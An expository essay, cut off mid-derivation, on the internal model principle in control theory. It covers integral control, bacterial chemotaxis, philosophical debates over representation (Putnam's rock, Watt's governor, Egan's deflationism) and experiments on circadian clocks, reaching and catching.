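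The figure of 1.11 also shows that z measures the effort needed to cancel the disturbance. This effort equals the disturbance only when the cooling unit works as intended.

This tolerance does not extend to the controller itself. If the integrator leaks 1 per cent of its total each hour, so that dz/dt = x − 0.01z, an error of about 0.01 remains permanently. Sontag calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions. Ruffini notes that, without further assumptions, there is generally no complete counterpart for nonlinear systems with the same guarantees.

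### How the thermostat escapes

Purdue University's *The Internal Model Principle* (2018), a course handout, quotes an intuitive version: "Any good regulator must create a model of the dynamic structure of the environment". An on-off thermostat is a counterexample. It keeps the room within a one-degree band, which is good regulation by most people's standards, but the error never settles at zero, so the theorem does not apply. (The Liège glossary lists a heating system with a thermostat as an example of integral control. That is true of devices that add up the error, but a bimetallic strip does not.)

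The heater's behaviour still reflects the disturbance. In the earlier example, an open window doubled the heat loss, and the heater then ran for twice as much of the time. Its average output equals the loss in both cases, so an observer with a log of the heater's activity could work out the size of the draught. But the thermostat stores only one bit, not the average. If its sensor stuck at 20 °C, the heater would stay on or off indefinitely, whereas an integral controller whose sensor stuck at zero error would keep cancelling the same disturbance.

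Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias, in *An Approximate Internal Model Principle* (2008), prove that a system contains an approximate internal model if it detects changes in its input and then returns almost to its target. This theorem doesn't cover the thermostat either, because it assumes that the error eventually changes slowly as well as being small. The room in the example always cools by half a degree an hour or warms by two degrees an hour, however narrow the thermostat's band is.

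The theorem also doesn't cover proportional control with an enormous k, even though its error is tiny and steady. Andrews and colleagues assume that the system's equations change smoothly as the permitted error shrinks to zero, but k would have to grow without limit.

### The abstract version

Wonham also developed a version of the principle that does not depend on linear equations. Thobani sets out its four assumptions:

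1. *Internal stability.* The state of the exosystem determines the states of the controller and the plant.
2. *Detectability of the exosystem.* When regulation is perfect, the full sequence of controller states reveals which state the exosystem started in.
3. *Perfect regulation.* The system eventually enters the good set and stays there.
4. *Error feedback.* While the system is in the good set, the controller's present state alone determines its next state.

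The conclusion is that the controller has dynamics of its own in the good set, and that different exosystem states always go with different controller states. The first part follows from the last two assumptions. For the second, internal stability guarantees a mapping from exosystem states to controller states, so, as Thobani points out, the only thing left to prove is that the mapping never sends two exosystem states to the same controller state. If it did, the controller would pass through the same sequence from then on in both cases. The sequence would then be no help in telling which state the exosystem had started in, which contradicts detectability.

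A greenhouse whose surroundings cycle through morning, noon, evening and night might need the same gentle heating in the morning and evening, none at noon, and full heating at night. If its controller receives no error signal, one state for each level of heating is not enough. The controller needs separate states for morning and evening, because gentle heating must change to no heating after the morning and to full heating after the evening. Conant and Ashby's definition of "model" does not require this distinction, and their mapping could treat morning and evening alike.

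In this version, the good set can be a range of temperatures, so a thermostat can satisfy the assumption of perfect regulation. But it violates the assumption of error feedback, because it still responds to the temperature within that range. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain more generally that when there is noise, a controller has to react to it to keep the system within a margin around the target. They conclude that many control strategies violate the error feedback assumption.

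Baltieri and colleagues have a different objection to Hepburn and Wonham's formulation, which assumes that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system once regulation has succeeded. They find this assumption, which amounts to Thobani's internal stability, strong and hard to motivate in practice. It could fail, for example, if a greenhouse controller held 22 °C in bright sun either with the vents half open and the heater off, or with the vents fully open and the heater on low, depending on what it did the day before. Regulation would be perfect, but one state of the environment would go with two states of the system.

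The assumption is natural for stable linear systems, where the effects of the starting point fade. The integral controller, for example, ends at x = 0 and z = 1 wherever it starts. The objection is therefore strongest for nonlinear systems, where the abstract version was supposed to add something.

Without the assumption, Baltieri and colleagues can still prove that the controller models the whole settled system, including the environment, the plant and the controller itself. They define a model as a mapping from the states of one system onto those of another that preserves how the states change. The mapping may merge states, so a device with a single state, like the brick that wedges the greenhouse vents open, models everything. The detectability assumption in Wonham's version excludes the brick, though Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring and a rock on a beach still qualify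 as models.

Baltieri and colleagues also locate this kind of model outside the regulator. They treat the mapping as part of a designer's or control theorist's description of the two systems, rather than as a mechanism inside one of them. They then show that an observer can interpret such a mapping as a simple kind of belief. The abstract principle is therefore less clearly about internal models than its name suggests, whereas in the linear example the integrator is easy to identify.

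### Adaptation in swimming bacteria

Biologists have found what looks like an integrator in a living cell. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. Its receptors bind attractants, such as certain nutrients, and receptor activity controls how often it tumbles. When the concentration of an attractant suddenly rises, receptor activity drops and the cell tumbles less. *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) describes how the cell adapts over the next few minutes. Its tumbling returns to the earlier rate although the attractant is still there, so the cell can still respond to further changes. Adaptation is called *perfect* if the tumbling rate returns exactly to its earlier value.

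The cell adapts by adding methyl groups, small chemical tags, to its receptors or removing them. An enzyme called CheR attaches the tags, which raises activity, and another, CheB, removes them. In a model by Barkai and Leibler, CheR works at a constant rate r, while CheB acts only on active receptors. If m is the amount of methylation and A the activity, then, in simplified form,

dm/dt = r − bA = b(A₀ − A), where A₀ = r/b

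Methylation stops changing only when A equals A₀, which does not depend on the concentration of attractant. The variable m corresponds to z in the room example, since it adds up the difference between the activity and its resting level. *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis Through Integral Feedback Control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that integral control is built into the structure of the Barkai–Leibler model, and argued that some form of it is necessary for perfect adaptation that survives changes in the cell's chemistry.

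The main experimental support comes from Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), who varied the amounts of the proteins in the chemotaxis network and measured how the cells responded to attractants. The cells' steady-state behaviour and adaptation time depended strongly on the protein levels, but the precision of adaptation did not. The equation predicts this pattern. Changing r or b changes the resting level A₀ and the speed of the return, but the activity still returns to that cell's resting level.

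Sontag derives the integrator from different assumptions. Francis and Wonham's theorem starts from a system already divided into plant and controller, and it assumes that regulation continues despite arbitrary changes in the plant. For a bacterium, those changes would include arbitrary direct connections between the attractant and the motors, which an experimenter could hardly check. Sontag assumes instead that the output responds to sudden changes in the input. This suits biology, where cells often need to respond to a change before returning to normal, but not a car's suspension, which should ideally keep passengers from feeling a bump at all. He proves that, under some technical conditions, a system that adapts to a class of inputs contains a part that is driven only by the output and can generate every input in the class.

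However, this part may appear only after an analyst has chosen new variables. Consider a circuit in which the input c affects the output y along two paths, one direct and the other through an intermediate chemical f that cancels the first:

df/dt = c − f, dy/dt = c − f − y

For any constant c, f settles at c and y returns to zero, so the circuit adapts perfectly. The output y does not influence f. But if v = f − y, subtracting the equations gives dv/dt = y, so v is an integrator driven by the output, and it settles at c. An analyst calculates v, and no chemical in the circuit has that concentration.

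Biologists call circuits of this type incoherent feed-forward loops, and *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* (2013) mentions them as another way for a system to adapt. Perfect adaptation alone therefore does not show that a cell stores the integral of its error in any particular molecule. The precision of the feed-forward circuit depends on a close balance between its two paths. If the path through f weakens by 10 per cent, the output settles at 0.1c instead of zero. Alon and colleagues measured precision that survives large changes in protein levels, which is better evidence for feedback through methylation.

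Even so, the biological integrator is probably imperfect. In the receptor model that Andrews and colleagues analyse, adaptation is exact only if CheB removes methyl groups from active receptors at the same rate whether or not they have bound the attractant. A small difference between the rates leaves a small permanent error. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell.

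### What the bacterium models

In the technical sense, the bacterium contains a model of a source of constant signals, but this model describes very little of the bacterium's surroundings. It includes nothing about where nutrients come from or how they spread through water. The same integrator would work for any attractant at any concentration, and an engineer could use it in a room controller without changing the equation.

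The amount of methylation is more informative than the integrator, because it depends on the concentration the cell has adapted to. A biologist could use it to estimate that concentration, but only if they knew about the rest of the cell. Two bacteria in the same broth with different amounts of CheR have different resting levels of activity and so need different amounts of methylation. Like z in the room with the weak cooling unit, m measures the adjustment its own system needs.

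It is also doubtful that the mechanism's purpose is to cancel a constant background. A swimming bacterium meets changing concentrations, partly because it moves. Dufour, Fu and colleagues point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2014) that integral feedback guarantees a return to the resting level only when the input stays constant, and that the cell's behaviour can keep its sensors away from that level. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* (2006) treats integral control as a way of measuring how fast the concentration is changing while filtering out noise, with perfect adaptation as a consequence. On this account, methylation is a running record of recent concentrations, and the cell's response depends on how the current concentration differs from that record. The record affects where the cell goes, but the cell does not use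 it to predict the concentration it will meet next.

Sontag suggests that circadian clocks may similarly be internal models of day and night. Such a clock would be the biological counterpart of the oscillator in the room example, and a better candidate for a model in the everyday sense. Many organisms kept in constant darkness still follow a cycle of roughly 24 hours, so the clock keeps producing the pattern without daylight to drive it.

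## When an internal state represents something for the system itself

A biological clock that keeps time in the dark seems more like a model than a spring does if the spring moves only when pushed. Wonham's abstract definition of an internal model does not distinguish them, because it requires only that the controller's present state determine its next state during perfect regulation and that different exosystem states correspond to different controller states. Thobani's counterexamples, a bicycle spring and a beach rock, show how weak these requirements are.

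One can respond to such a loose definition by looking for a better one, giving up the concept, or accepting that models are nearly everywhere. Thobani looks for a better definition, partly because people in other fields rely on the theorems. He points to psychologists who use Conant and Ashby's result to argue that the brain simulates possible futures, and to an advice paper for robotics students that cites both theorems as showing that learning the best policy entails learning a model.

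### A bicycle spring and a rock on a beach

In the bicycle example, the exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, the plant is the frame, and the controller is the suspension spring. The ground's state consists of its height and how much that height will change by the next moment. The spring's state consists of two matching numbers, its length and the change in its length. Regulation counts as perfect when the frame is neither rising nor falling, which happens exactly when the ground is level.

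Thobani then specifies ground that gradually levels out. Each change in height is half the one before until the change drops below 0.1, and after that the ground is flat. If the ground starts at 0 cm and first rises by 0.8 cm, its heights are 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and finally 1.55 cm. If each height squeezes the spring to a different length, the spring's states match the ground's states one for one. The ground's present state fixes its next state, so the spring's present state fixes its next state too. Once the ground is flat, the force on the spring stops changing and the spring receives no error signal. The spring therefore meets the definition, and Thobani shows that the example also meets the principle's four assumptions.

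The physics in the example is not quite right. A bicycle's spring carries the same weight on a level road at the top of a hill as at the bottom, so once the frame has settled, the spring's length does not vary with height. A spring squeezed between the ground and a fixed overhead rail would behave as the example requires, though, and the argument does not depend on using a bicycle.

Thobani gives two reasons for denying that the spring is a model. First, the spring doesn't use the correspondence to determine its length, because the correspondence is a by-product of the ground pushing on it. Second, the spring can't operate without the ground. A person with a conversion table could read the ground's present height off the spring, but nobody could use the spring to predict the height of the road ahead.

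A defender of the principle could add a condition that the exosystem must not act on the controller while regulation is perfect. That excludes the spring but not the rock. Waves reach a beach at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, alternately high and low. The wave at time 0 throws the rock far up the beach if it is high, or drags it down to the seabed if it is low, and the rock then stays where it is. The rock also contains a clock, meaning a part that is in a different state at every moment, such as its slowly decaying radioactive atoms. The table shows which wave arrives in each case.

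| Where the rock lies | Even times (0, 2, 4 …) | Odd times (1, 3, 5 …) |
|---|---|---|
| On the beach | High | Low |
| On the seabed | Low | High |

We can sort the rock's states into two groups. One contains "on the beach at an even time" and "on the seabed at an odd time", and the other contains the rest. The rock is in the first group whenever the wave is high and in the second whenever the wave is low, although no wave has touched it since time 0.

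The grouping is contrived. Thobani defined the groups by the waves that go with them, and he explains that an observer who wants to predict the waves from the rock therefore needs another way to tell which group it is in. A list of the states in each group would be infinitely long, because the clock never repeats. This argument is less convincing for waves as regular as these, since someone who could work out the time from the remaining radioactivity would only have to check whether that time was even. But then the person would be modelling the waves, using their own rule about even and odd times. The rock would supply only the time and a record of the first wave, and would do nothing with either.

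### Can a rock run any program?

Thobani borrows the clock and the regrouping from a dispute about computation. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument with a machine that alternates between states A and B.

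Putnam argued that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because the radiation and gravity that reach it keep changing. If "A" stands for all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes of a seven-minute period, and "B" stands for all the others in that period, then the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. The same method works for any automaton of this kind, so if running the right program were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds. Putnam took this as a reason to reject the theory that minds are programs.

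Chalmers replied that a machine's rules also cover what would happen in states it never reaches and in circumstances that never arise. The rock might have gone into a state that belongs to neither group if a gust of wind had hit it at 12:03. He noted that a videotape of somebody's life also goes through the right sequence, but it could not have gone through a different one.

This requirement is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Chalmers proved that an object can meet it for any automaton without inputs if the object contains a reliable clock and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever state it is put in, such as a scratch on a rock. He concluded that such automata are too simple to describe minds, because their states can only follow a single sequence that ends in a loop. Adding inputs makes the requirement stricter, but still too weak. Suppose a device prints zero for every number it receives,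 has a dial, and records its inputs. Under the resulting definition, it counts as testing whether each number is prime before printing zero.

Chalmers's solution was to consider automata whose states have many separate parts. Each part must correspond to a different region of the physical object, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. A contrived system could still meet these conditions, but only if every part recorded the state of every other part at each step. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after a hundred steps. He thought that even these impossibly large systems should not count, but he left open how to exclude them.

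Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes that unrealised possibilities matter. He defends the weaker claim that over a limited time every open system implements the *trace* of a program, the sequence of states the program goes through on one run. Chalmers had already distinguished a trace from a full implementation, so they disagree over whether a mind could depend on anything more than the trace. Chalmers also accepted that one object may run several programs at once and that an observer can choose which to describe, but he insisted that each description is still objectively true or false.

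The exosystem in Wonham's definition runs through its states without any input, so a clock and a dial can imitate it. Chalmers's remedy suggests a stricter definition of a model, in which separate parts of the controller match separate parts of the environment and interact in the same way. Far fewer objects would satisfy this definition, but it would not be enough for representation, because two clocks from the same factory match part for part and neither represents the other.

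### What a representation needs besides a match

Many accounts require that something use a representation, because a representation that nothing uses can't guide behavior. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, describes three components: the thing represented, the state that carries information about it, and a user that acts on the state. The philosopher William Ramsey asks for more. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* (Miłkowski, 2015) describes his "job description challenge" as the task of saying what role a state plays in a system that makes it a representation. Being one link in a chain of causes is not enough, and Ramsey holds that simple detectors don't qualify.

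Without Ramsey's addition, use is a very weak condition. A doorbell that rings when somebody presses the button could count as using a representation of the visitor. But the addition may exclude states that neuroscientists commonly describe as representations. Bechtel argues that these low-level states should count because the brain probably builds its more sophisticated representations out of them.

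Thobani himself proposes that a model's structure must correspond to its target's in a way that a controller or person can exploit to succeed at some task. A street map meets this condition, because the relations between its lines match the relations between streets and a walker relies on the match. Nothing uses the rock's correspondence with the waves in this way. But many representations have no such structure. The word "frost" does not resemble frost, and the memory in Wentworth's theorem could consist of arbitrary labels. Bechtel treats a representation's format as a separate question from whether it stands in for something, and points out that psychologists argued about whether mental images are like pictures or like sentences without doubting that they represent. So exploited structure is better suited to defining models than to defining representations in general. Thobani allows for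 this, since he claims that all models are representations but does not claim the reverse.

*Decoupling* is a model's ability to keep running when the thing it models is not acting on it. Thobani credits this requirement to Rick Grush. The spring example shows why the requirement is appealing, and so do tasks that involve absent things, such as planning a journey. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such tasks "representation-hungry". Rats can find their way in complete darkness, and the usual explanation is that they have a map of their surroundings in their heads. In the room example, the oscillator controller is partly decoupled, because it keeps producing its wave while the error is zero.

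Someone looking at a cup sees it as having a certain shape and being a certain distance away, even though the cup is acting on her eyes the whole time. If representation required complete decoupling, sight would therefore involve no representation. Thobani thinks that even models need not be completely decoupled and that a weaker degree may be enough. He adds that a controller with feedback is never completely cut off from its surroundings, since any error would bring in new information. Decoupling is also not sufficient for representation, because the rock has it.

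None of this explains how a representation can be wrong. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a mercury column carries information about temperature because the two reliably vary together. Information in this sense can't be false, since even when a lamp heats the thermometer, the column correctly indicates the temperature of its own glass. Dretske therefore added the idea of *function*. A state represents what it is supposed to indicate, and it misrepresents when it occurs without indicating that. Its function depends on why it is there, which natural selection or a designer can explain. Nicholas Shea, a more recent defender of this approach, adds learning as another possible explanation.

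Ruth Millikan argued that a state with the right function need not be reliable. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, though that is their function. Similarly, a radiation leak detector might give only false alarms because no leak ever happens, but each one would still mean "radiation leak".

The best-known difficulty with function is that it may not settle whether certain cells in a frog's eye represent bugs or just small moving blobs. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that fire when a small blob moves across their field. Bechtel calls them bug detectors because the frog responds to them in a way suited to catching bugs. But the ancestors of today's frogs survived by snapping at small moving blobs in places where most such blobs were bugs, so evolution would have gone the same way whether the cells were "for" bugs or "for" blobs. Jerry Fodor pressed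 this objection. The distinction matters because a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if the cells represent bugs, but not if they represent blobs.

Function also depends on the past. Suppose that parts in a scrapyard fell together by accident into an exact copy of a working thermostat. The copy would have no designer and no history of selection, so its strip would represent nothing, yet it would control a room's heating as well as the original. Defenders can reply that the functions of hearts and other organs also come from their history. This reply may not satisfy someone who wants to know what a state does for the system now.

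Mark Bickhard and Miłkowski look for the standard of correctness inside the system. A biologist can tell that the frog has snapped at a pellet, but if nothing in the frog registers the mistake, it is a mistake only from the biologist's point of view. Miłkowski therefore requires *system-detectable error*, meaning that the system must be able to evaluate the information it has and find it wrong. He lists three ways to do this. A system can compare independent sources of information, act on an assumption and treat failure as evidence against it, or predict its next input and compare the prediction with what arrives.

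Ordinary feedback doesn't let a thermostat detect its own mistakes, because "error" in engineering means that the room is at the wrong temperature, not that the reading is wrong. To detect a wrong reading, the thermostat would need an addition such as a second sensor or a stored figure for how fast the room should warm. With the stored figure, it could flag a sensor failure if the reading had not moved after an hour of heating.

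Miłkowski's condition seems too strict for some cases. Someone under a lifelong illusion represents the world wrongly, even if she has no means of finding out. He could answer that she can detect many other errors, but then a single state might count as a representation because of abilities unrelated to it. Miłkowski recognises that the condition is also insufficient by itself. A robot might use a standard error-detecting code to check its stored data for accidental changes, but this would not make the data represent anything. Following Tyler Burge, he also requires that a correct explanation of the system mention the thing represented.

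### Watt's governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor has become the standard test case for these conditions. A steam engine's flywheel should turn at a constant speed even when the load and steam pressure vary. Watt connected the flywheel to a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls fall and the linkage opens the valve.

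For a simple governor with light arms of length L, hinged at the spindle and turning steadily at angular speed ω, the angle θ between arm and spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (Lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44° at 50 revolutions a minute and 60° at 60. Below about 42 revolutions a minute the arms hang straight down, so the angle no longer distinguishes one speed from another. Like proportional control, the governor leaves a lasting error, and under a heavier load the engine settles at a slightly lower speed.

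In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that cognition might not need representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps. Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it, but he denied that the arm angle is a representation. Bechtel quotes his four arguments and answers each one.

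The objection Bechtel considers most important is that representation explains nothing about the governor, since ordinary explanations of how it works never mention representation. Bechtel replies that they do mention it, but in different words. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could use. Understanding how the governor works requires knowing that the arms register the speed.

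This reply only partly succeeds. It explains why Watt put the arms there, but we can explain how the governor works by saying that the speed sets the angle and the angle sets the valve, without adding that the angle stands in for the speed. Bechtel's reasoning also seems to apply to every rod and joint in the linkage, because each moves with the speed and something further along responds to it, so it is hard to see why only the arms should count as a representation.

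Bechtel does better against van Gelder's other arguments. Van Gelder said a correlation between arm angle and engine speed is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and adds that the valve uses the angle. Van Gelder also denied that there is a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind the engine except when the speed is steady. If the load drops and the engine jumps from 50 to 60 revolutions a minute, the arms stay for a moment near 44°, the angle for 50. Bechtel considers this a brief misrepresentation, which any theory of representation should allow for.

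Van Gelder's deepest argument was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. But a state can stand in for something that it also affects. For example, a driver perceives her speed even though she changes it by easing off the accelerator when she sees that she is going too fast.

Miłkowski agrees with van Gelder that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed, but his reason is that the governor has no way to detect its own errors. When the arms lag, or when a rusty hinge holds them at 44° while the engine runs too fast, an onlooker can say that the governor has the speed wrong, but nothing in the governor can detect this. It never checks its earlier signal to the valve, and only behaves differently once the arms have moved. Bechtel agrees about how the governor works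 but has a different view of what a representation is. He holds that the angle represents the speed because the valve uses it.

Isaac suggests that opponents of representation have relied too much on intuitions about devices this simple, and recommends considering analogue computers such as the MONIAC, which used flowing water to model a national economy. The MONIAC seems to represent something if any machine does, though like the simpler devices it consists of continuously interacting quantities rather than steps in a program.

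The on-off thermostat gets mixed results on the same conditions:

| Condition | Does the bend of the strip meet it? |
|---|---|
| Use by the system | Yes in Bechtel's sense, since the switch responds to it. Probably not in Ramsey's, since it is a simple detector. |
| Exploited correspondence | Barely. The bend varies smoothly with temperature, but the switch responds only at two thresholds. |
| Decoupling | No. The bend follows the strip's own temperature at every moment. |
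| Function | Yes, but the function comes from the people who designed it. |
| Error the system can detect | No. Nothing registers a mistake when a lamp warms the strip. |

The thermostat's single bit of memory doesn't change the result for decoupling, because it doesn't record how the room's temperature has changed since the heater last switched.

A philosopher who thinks use and a designer's purpose are enough for representation can therefore say that the strip represents the room's temperature. Representing the temperature in this sense is still less than having the beliefs discussed in the thermostat argument.

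### Content as a gloss

The dispute over the governor may persist because examining the machinery can't answer part of the question. *Deflating Mental Representation* (Egan, 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle*, the physical state that causes behaviour, from the content people assign to it. Egan holds that talk of representations refers to real causes of behaviour, while the content is a *gloss*, a description of those causes that suits someone's purposes. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) presents this as an alternative both to realism about content and to treating representations as useful fictions.

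Egan summarises her position in three claims in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026). The first is that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. The second is that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. The third is that people always attribute content for some practical purpose, to characterise features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

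In the sunny room, it is natural to say that the integral controller's running total z represents the sunlight. An engineer could connect the same controller to a leaking water tank and say that z represents the leak. The equation dz/dt = x is the same in both cases, and it explains why the error disappears. The words "sunlight" and "leak" help a reader see what the controller is for, but they may be slightly wrong, since z matches the sunlight only when the cooling unit works as intended.

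Coelho Mollo (2020), in *Deflationary Realism*, reaches a similar position by comparing brain states with public representations such as maps and road signs. We understand these representations well because we can watch people make and consult them. Cognitive scientists explain brain states in the same way, but the explanation fits only partly, since nobody inside the brain reads its states. Coelho Mollo treats the mismatches as idealisations of the kind scientific models often contain. A neuroscientist who speaks of a map in the brain can still be describing a real mechanism, just as a physicist who ignores friction still describes a real slope.

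Critics have criticized this compromise from opposite directions. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) accepts Egan's criteria for what counts as explanatory but argues that content meets them in some areas of neuroscience. According to the paper, Egan holds that the mathematical function a state computes is enough to explain the capacity. One reason to doubt this is that scientists often want to explain why a system succeeds. The oscillator controller computes the same function whatever the disturbance, but it removes the error only if the disturbance has the right frequency, so an explanation of its success has to mention the world outside. Egan could accept that and still deny that the match between the oscillator's frequency and the disturbance's is content.

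*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* objects that if content is only a convenient label, the original reason for positing representations is gone, and it would be simpler to say that some cognition has no content. That conclusion seems right for a thermostat, but it is much harder to accept for a person planning a holiday, whose thoughts about Lisbon appear to differ from her thoughts about Oslo whether or not anyone is explaining her behaviour.

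Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call Egan's two commitments "uneasy bedfellows". The combination faces a practical difficulty because researchers often find a vehicle by looking for activity that varies with something in the world, as Lettvin's group did with the frog. If the investigator's purposes determine what a state is about, they may also influence which bits of tissue the investigator picks out as a state.

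On Egan's view, a representation is partly internal and partly attributed, because its vehicle is inside the system but whoever explains the system supplies its content. Miłkowski would disagree in the case of rats. He argues that a rat choosing between routes anticipates where each one leads and can discover that it was wrong, so the rat's own mechanisms determine when the content is true. A deflationist can answer that the rat's brain subtracts one signal from another, and that "wrong" is our word for a large difference. Both can agree that it is an empirical question whether such anticipatory activity exists and whether disrupting it changes the rat's route.

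## Experiments that test for an internal model

Under ordinary conditions, an observer can describe a system well in terms of a model, whether or not the system contains one. Experimenters therefore test systems under unusual conditions. They can cut the system off from what it supposedly models and see whether its behaviour continues. They can change the environment and look for the specific errors an outdated model would cause. If they have access to the mechanism, they can also alter the supposed model and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

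Suppose a heating controller stores the rate at which a house warms, two degrees an hour, and uses it to get the house to 20 °C by seven in the morning. If the house cools to 14 °C overnight, the controller starts the heater at four. If new insulation then raises the rate to three degrees an hour, the controller still starts the heater at four, and the house reaches 20 °C at six. An on-off thermostat can't make this mistake, because it doesn't store a warming rate.

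A timer set for four o'clock would make the same mistake that night. On a milder night, when the house has cooled only to 16 °C, the controller waits until five, but the timer still starts the heating at four. A single error can come from a fixed routine that happened to suit the old conditions, so a pattern of errors across several conditions is much better evidence of a model.

### Clocks in constant darkness

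In 1729 the French astronomer Jean-Jacques d'Ortous de Mairan reported that a plant whose leaves open by day and fold at night kept doing so in a place without sunlight. The plant might have been following some other daily signal, such as the temperature. Later biologists answered this objection by measuring the length of the cycle. In constant conditions, most organisms settle into a cycle slightly longer or shorter than 24 hours and drift out of step with the day outside, which would not happen if a hidden daily signal were setting their cycle.

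Biologists have also altered the clock itself. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer described three mutant strains of fruit fly, all with changes in the same gene. In constant conditions, one strain had a cycle of about 19 hours, another about 28 hours, and the third had no regular rhythm.

The body clock also goes wrong in the way a stored expectation should. A traveller who flies from London to Tokyo feels sleepy at the wrong hours for several days, until the new pattern of light resets her clock. The clock is still an internal model in the engineer's sense even if, as a sceptic might say, it is only an oscillator that light pushes into step. But it models only the timing of day and night.

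### Reaching against a force

In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to make short reaches while holding the handle of a robot arm, whose motors could push on the hand. The force F depended on the hand's velocity v:

F = Bv

Here B is a table of numbers that sets the strength and direction of the robot's push. *The influence of catch trials on the consolidation of motor memory* shows how people respond to such a force. Without the force, their hands move in nearly straight lines. When the robot starts pushing at right angles to the movement, the path bends into a hook, and with practice it becomes nearly straight again.

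People could straighten their paths by tensing opposing muscles to make the arm stiff enough to resist a push from any side, or by learning what the robot does and pushing back by the right amount at the right moment. If the robot pushes rightwards with 15 newtons for each metre per second of the hand's speed, a hand moving at 0.4 metres per second has to push left with 6 newtons, and proportionately less as it slows down.

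Switching off the motors without warning separates these explanations. A stiff arm would move straight, but an arm that still pushes left would swing to the left. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi found that people's hands veered roughly opposite to their first deviations, which researchers call an *after-effect*. *Changes in muscle coordination patterns* reports that after the force had gone, people also largely kept the muscle coordination they had learned. *Visual Feedback Is Not Necessary for the Learning of Novel Dynamics* reports that people can learn such forces without seeing their movements, so they can't simply be learning to steer by sight.

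The learned correction also matches the timing of the force. *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements* (Levy, Pressman and colleagues, 2010) compared a group whose robot responded to the hand's current velocity with a group whose robot responded 50 milliseconds late. Both groups adapted. On occasional trials without the force, the deviations of the people used to the delay were shifted in time, as expected if they anticipated a late push, whereas stiffness alone would not produce this shift.

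What people learn is less certain. On one account, they change the commands they use to reach a given target. Models based on this account predict that the after-effect will mirror the first disturbed movement. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, found that this symmetry was absent or much weaker than predicted. They suggest that people behave as if they were aiming at a shifted target, much as a rower crossing a river aims upstream of the landing stage. On both accounts, people learn something that outlasts the force. But a rower who has learned to aim ten metres upstream doesn't need to know how fast the river flows, so an after-effect is better evidence of a stored correction than of a stored model of the force.

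### Catching a ball in orbit

Gravity is hard to remove from an experiment, but astronauts can work without its usual effects. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* describes an experiment that McIntyre and colleagues ran on the Neurolab space shuttle mission and published in 2001. The sample was tiny because the shuttle had a crew of only seven. The astronauts tried to catch an object that moved down towards the hand at a constant 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. On Earth, the object would have sped up as it fell.

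Suppose a catcher starts to move when he expects the ball to arrive in a time τ. If he assumes Earth's gravity, he expects a ball with speed v to cover a distance of vτ + gτ²/2 in that time, so he starts when the ball is that far away. In orbit the ball keeps its speed and takes τ + gτ²/(2v) to arrive. He therefore moves too early by

gτ²/(2v)

With τ = 0.2 seconds, he would be early by about 0.28 seconds for the slowest ball, 0.12 for the middle one and 0.07 for the fastest.

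The astronauts did move too early, and *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans* reports that their timing errors persisted after 14 days in orbit. People can reliably judge a constant speed by eye and use it to time horizontal catches, so practice should have removed the errors if the astronauts had relied entirely on what they saw. The review concludes that the persistent errors are consistent with an internal model in which descending objects accelerate. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* notes that on the ground, people in virtual reality adapt to unfamiliar gravities within a few trials but still perform worse than under Earth's gravity.

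The experiment makes it unlikely that the astronauts timed their catches from the ball's current position and speed alone. Their method had to include something specific to Earth, but this could have been a large set of habits, tuned by a lifetime of experience with falling objects, that each paired a distance and speed with a moment to move. Such habits would fail in orbit just as a stored value of g would. Testing speeds and distances that the catcher had never met on Earth would help distinguish the two, because a formula that uses g already covers those cases, but habits would have to be extended to them.

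### Running to catch a fly ball

A baseball fielder who runs to where a ball will land seems to need a prediction of the landing point, but she can manage without one. Let γ be the angle at which she looks up at the ball, V the ball's horizontal speed and T its total flight time. Without air resistance, the ball's height at time t is gt(T − t)/2. If the fielder is standing at the landing point, the ball is V(T − t) away horizontally, so

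tan γ = gt / (2V)

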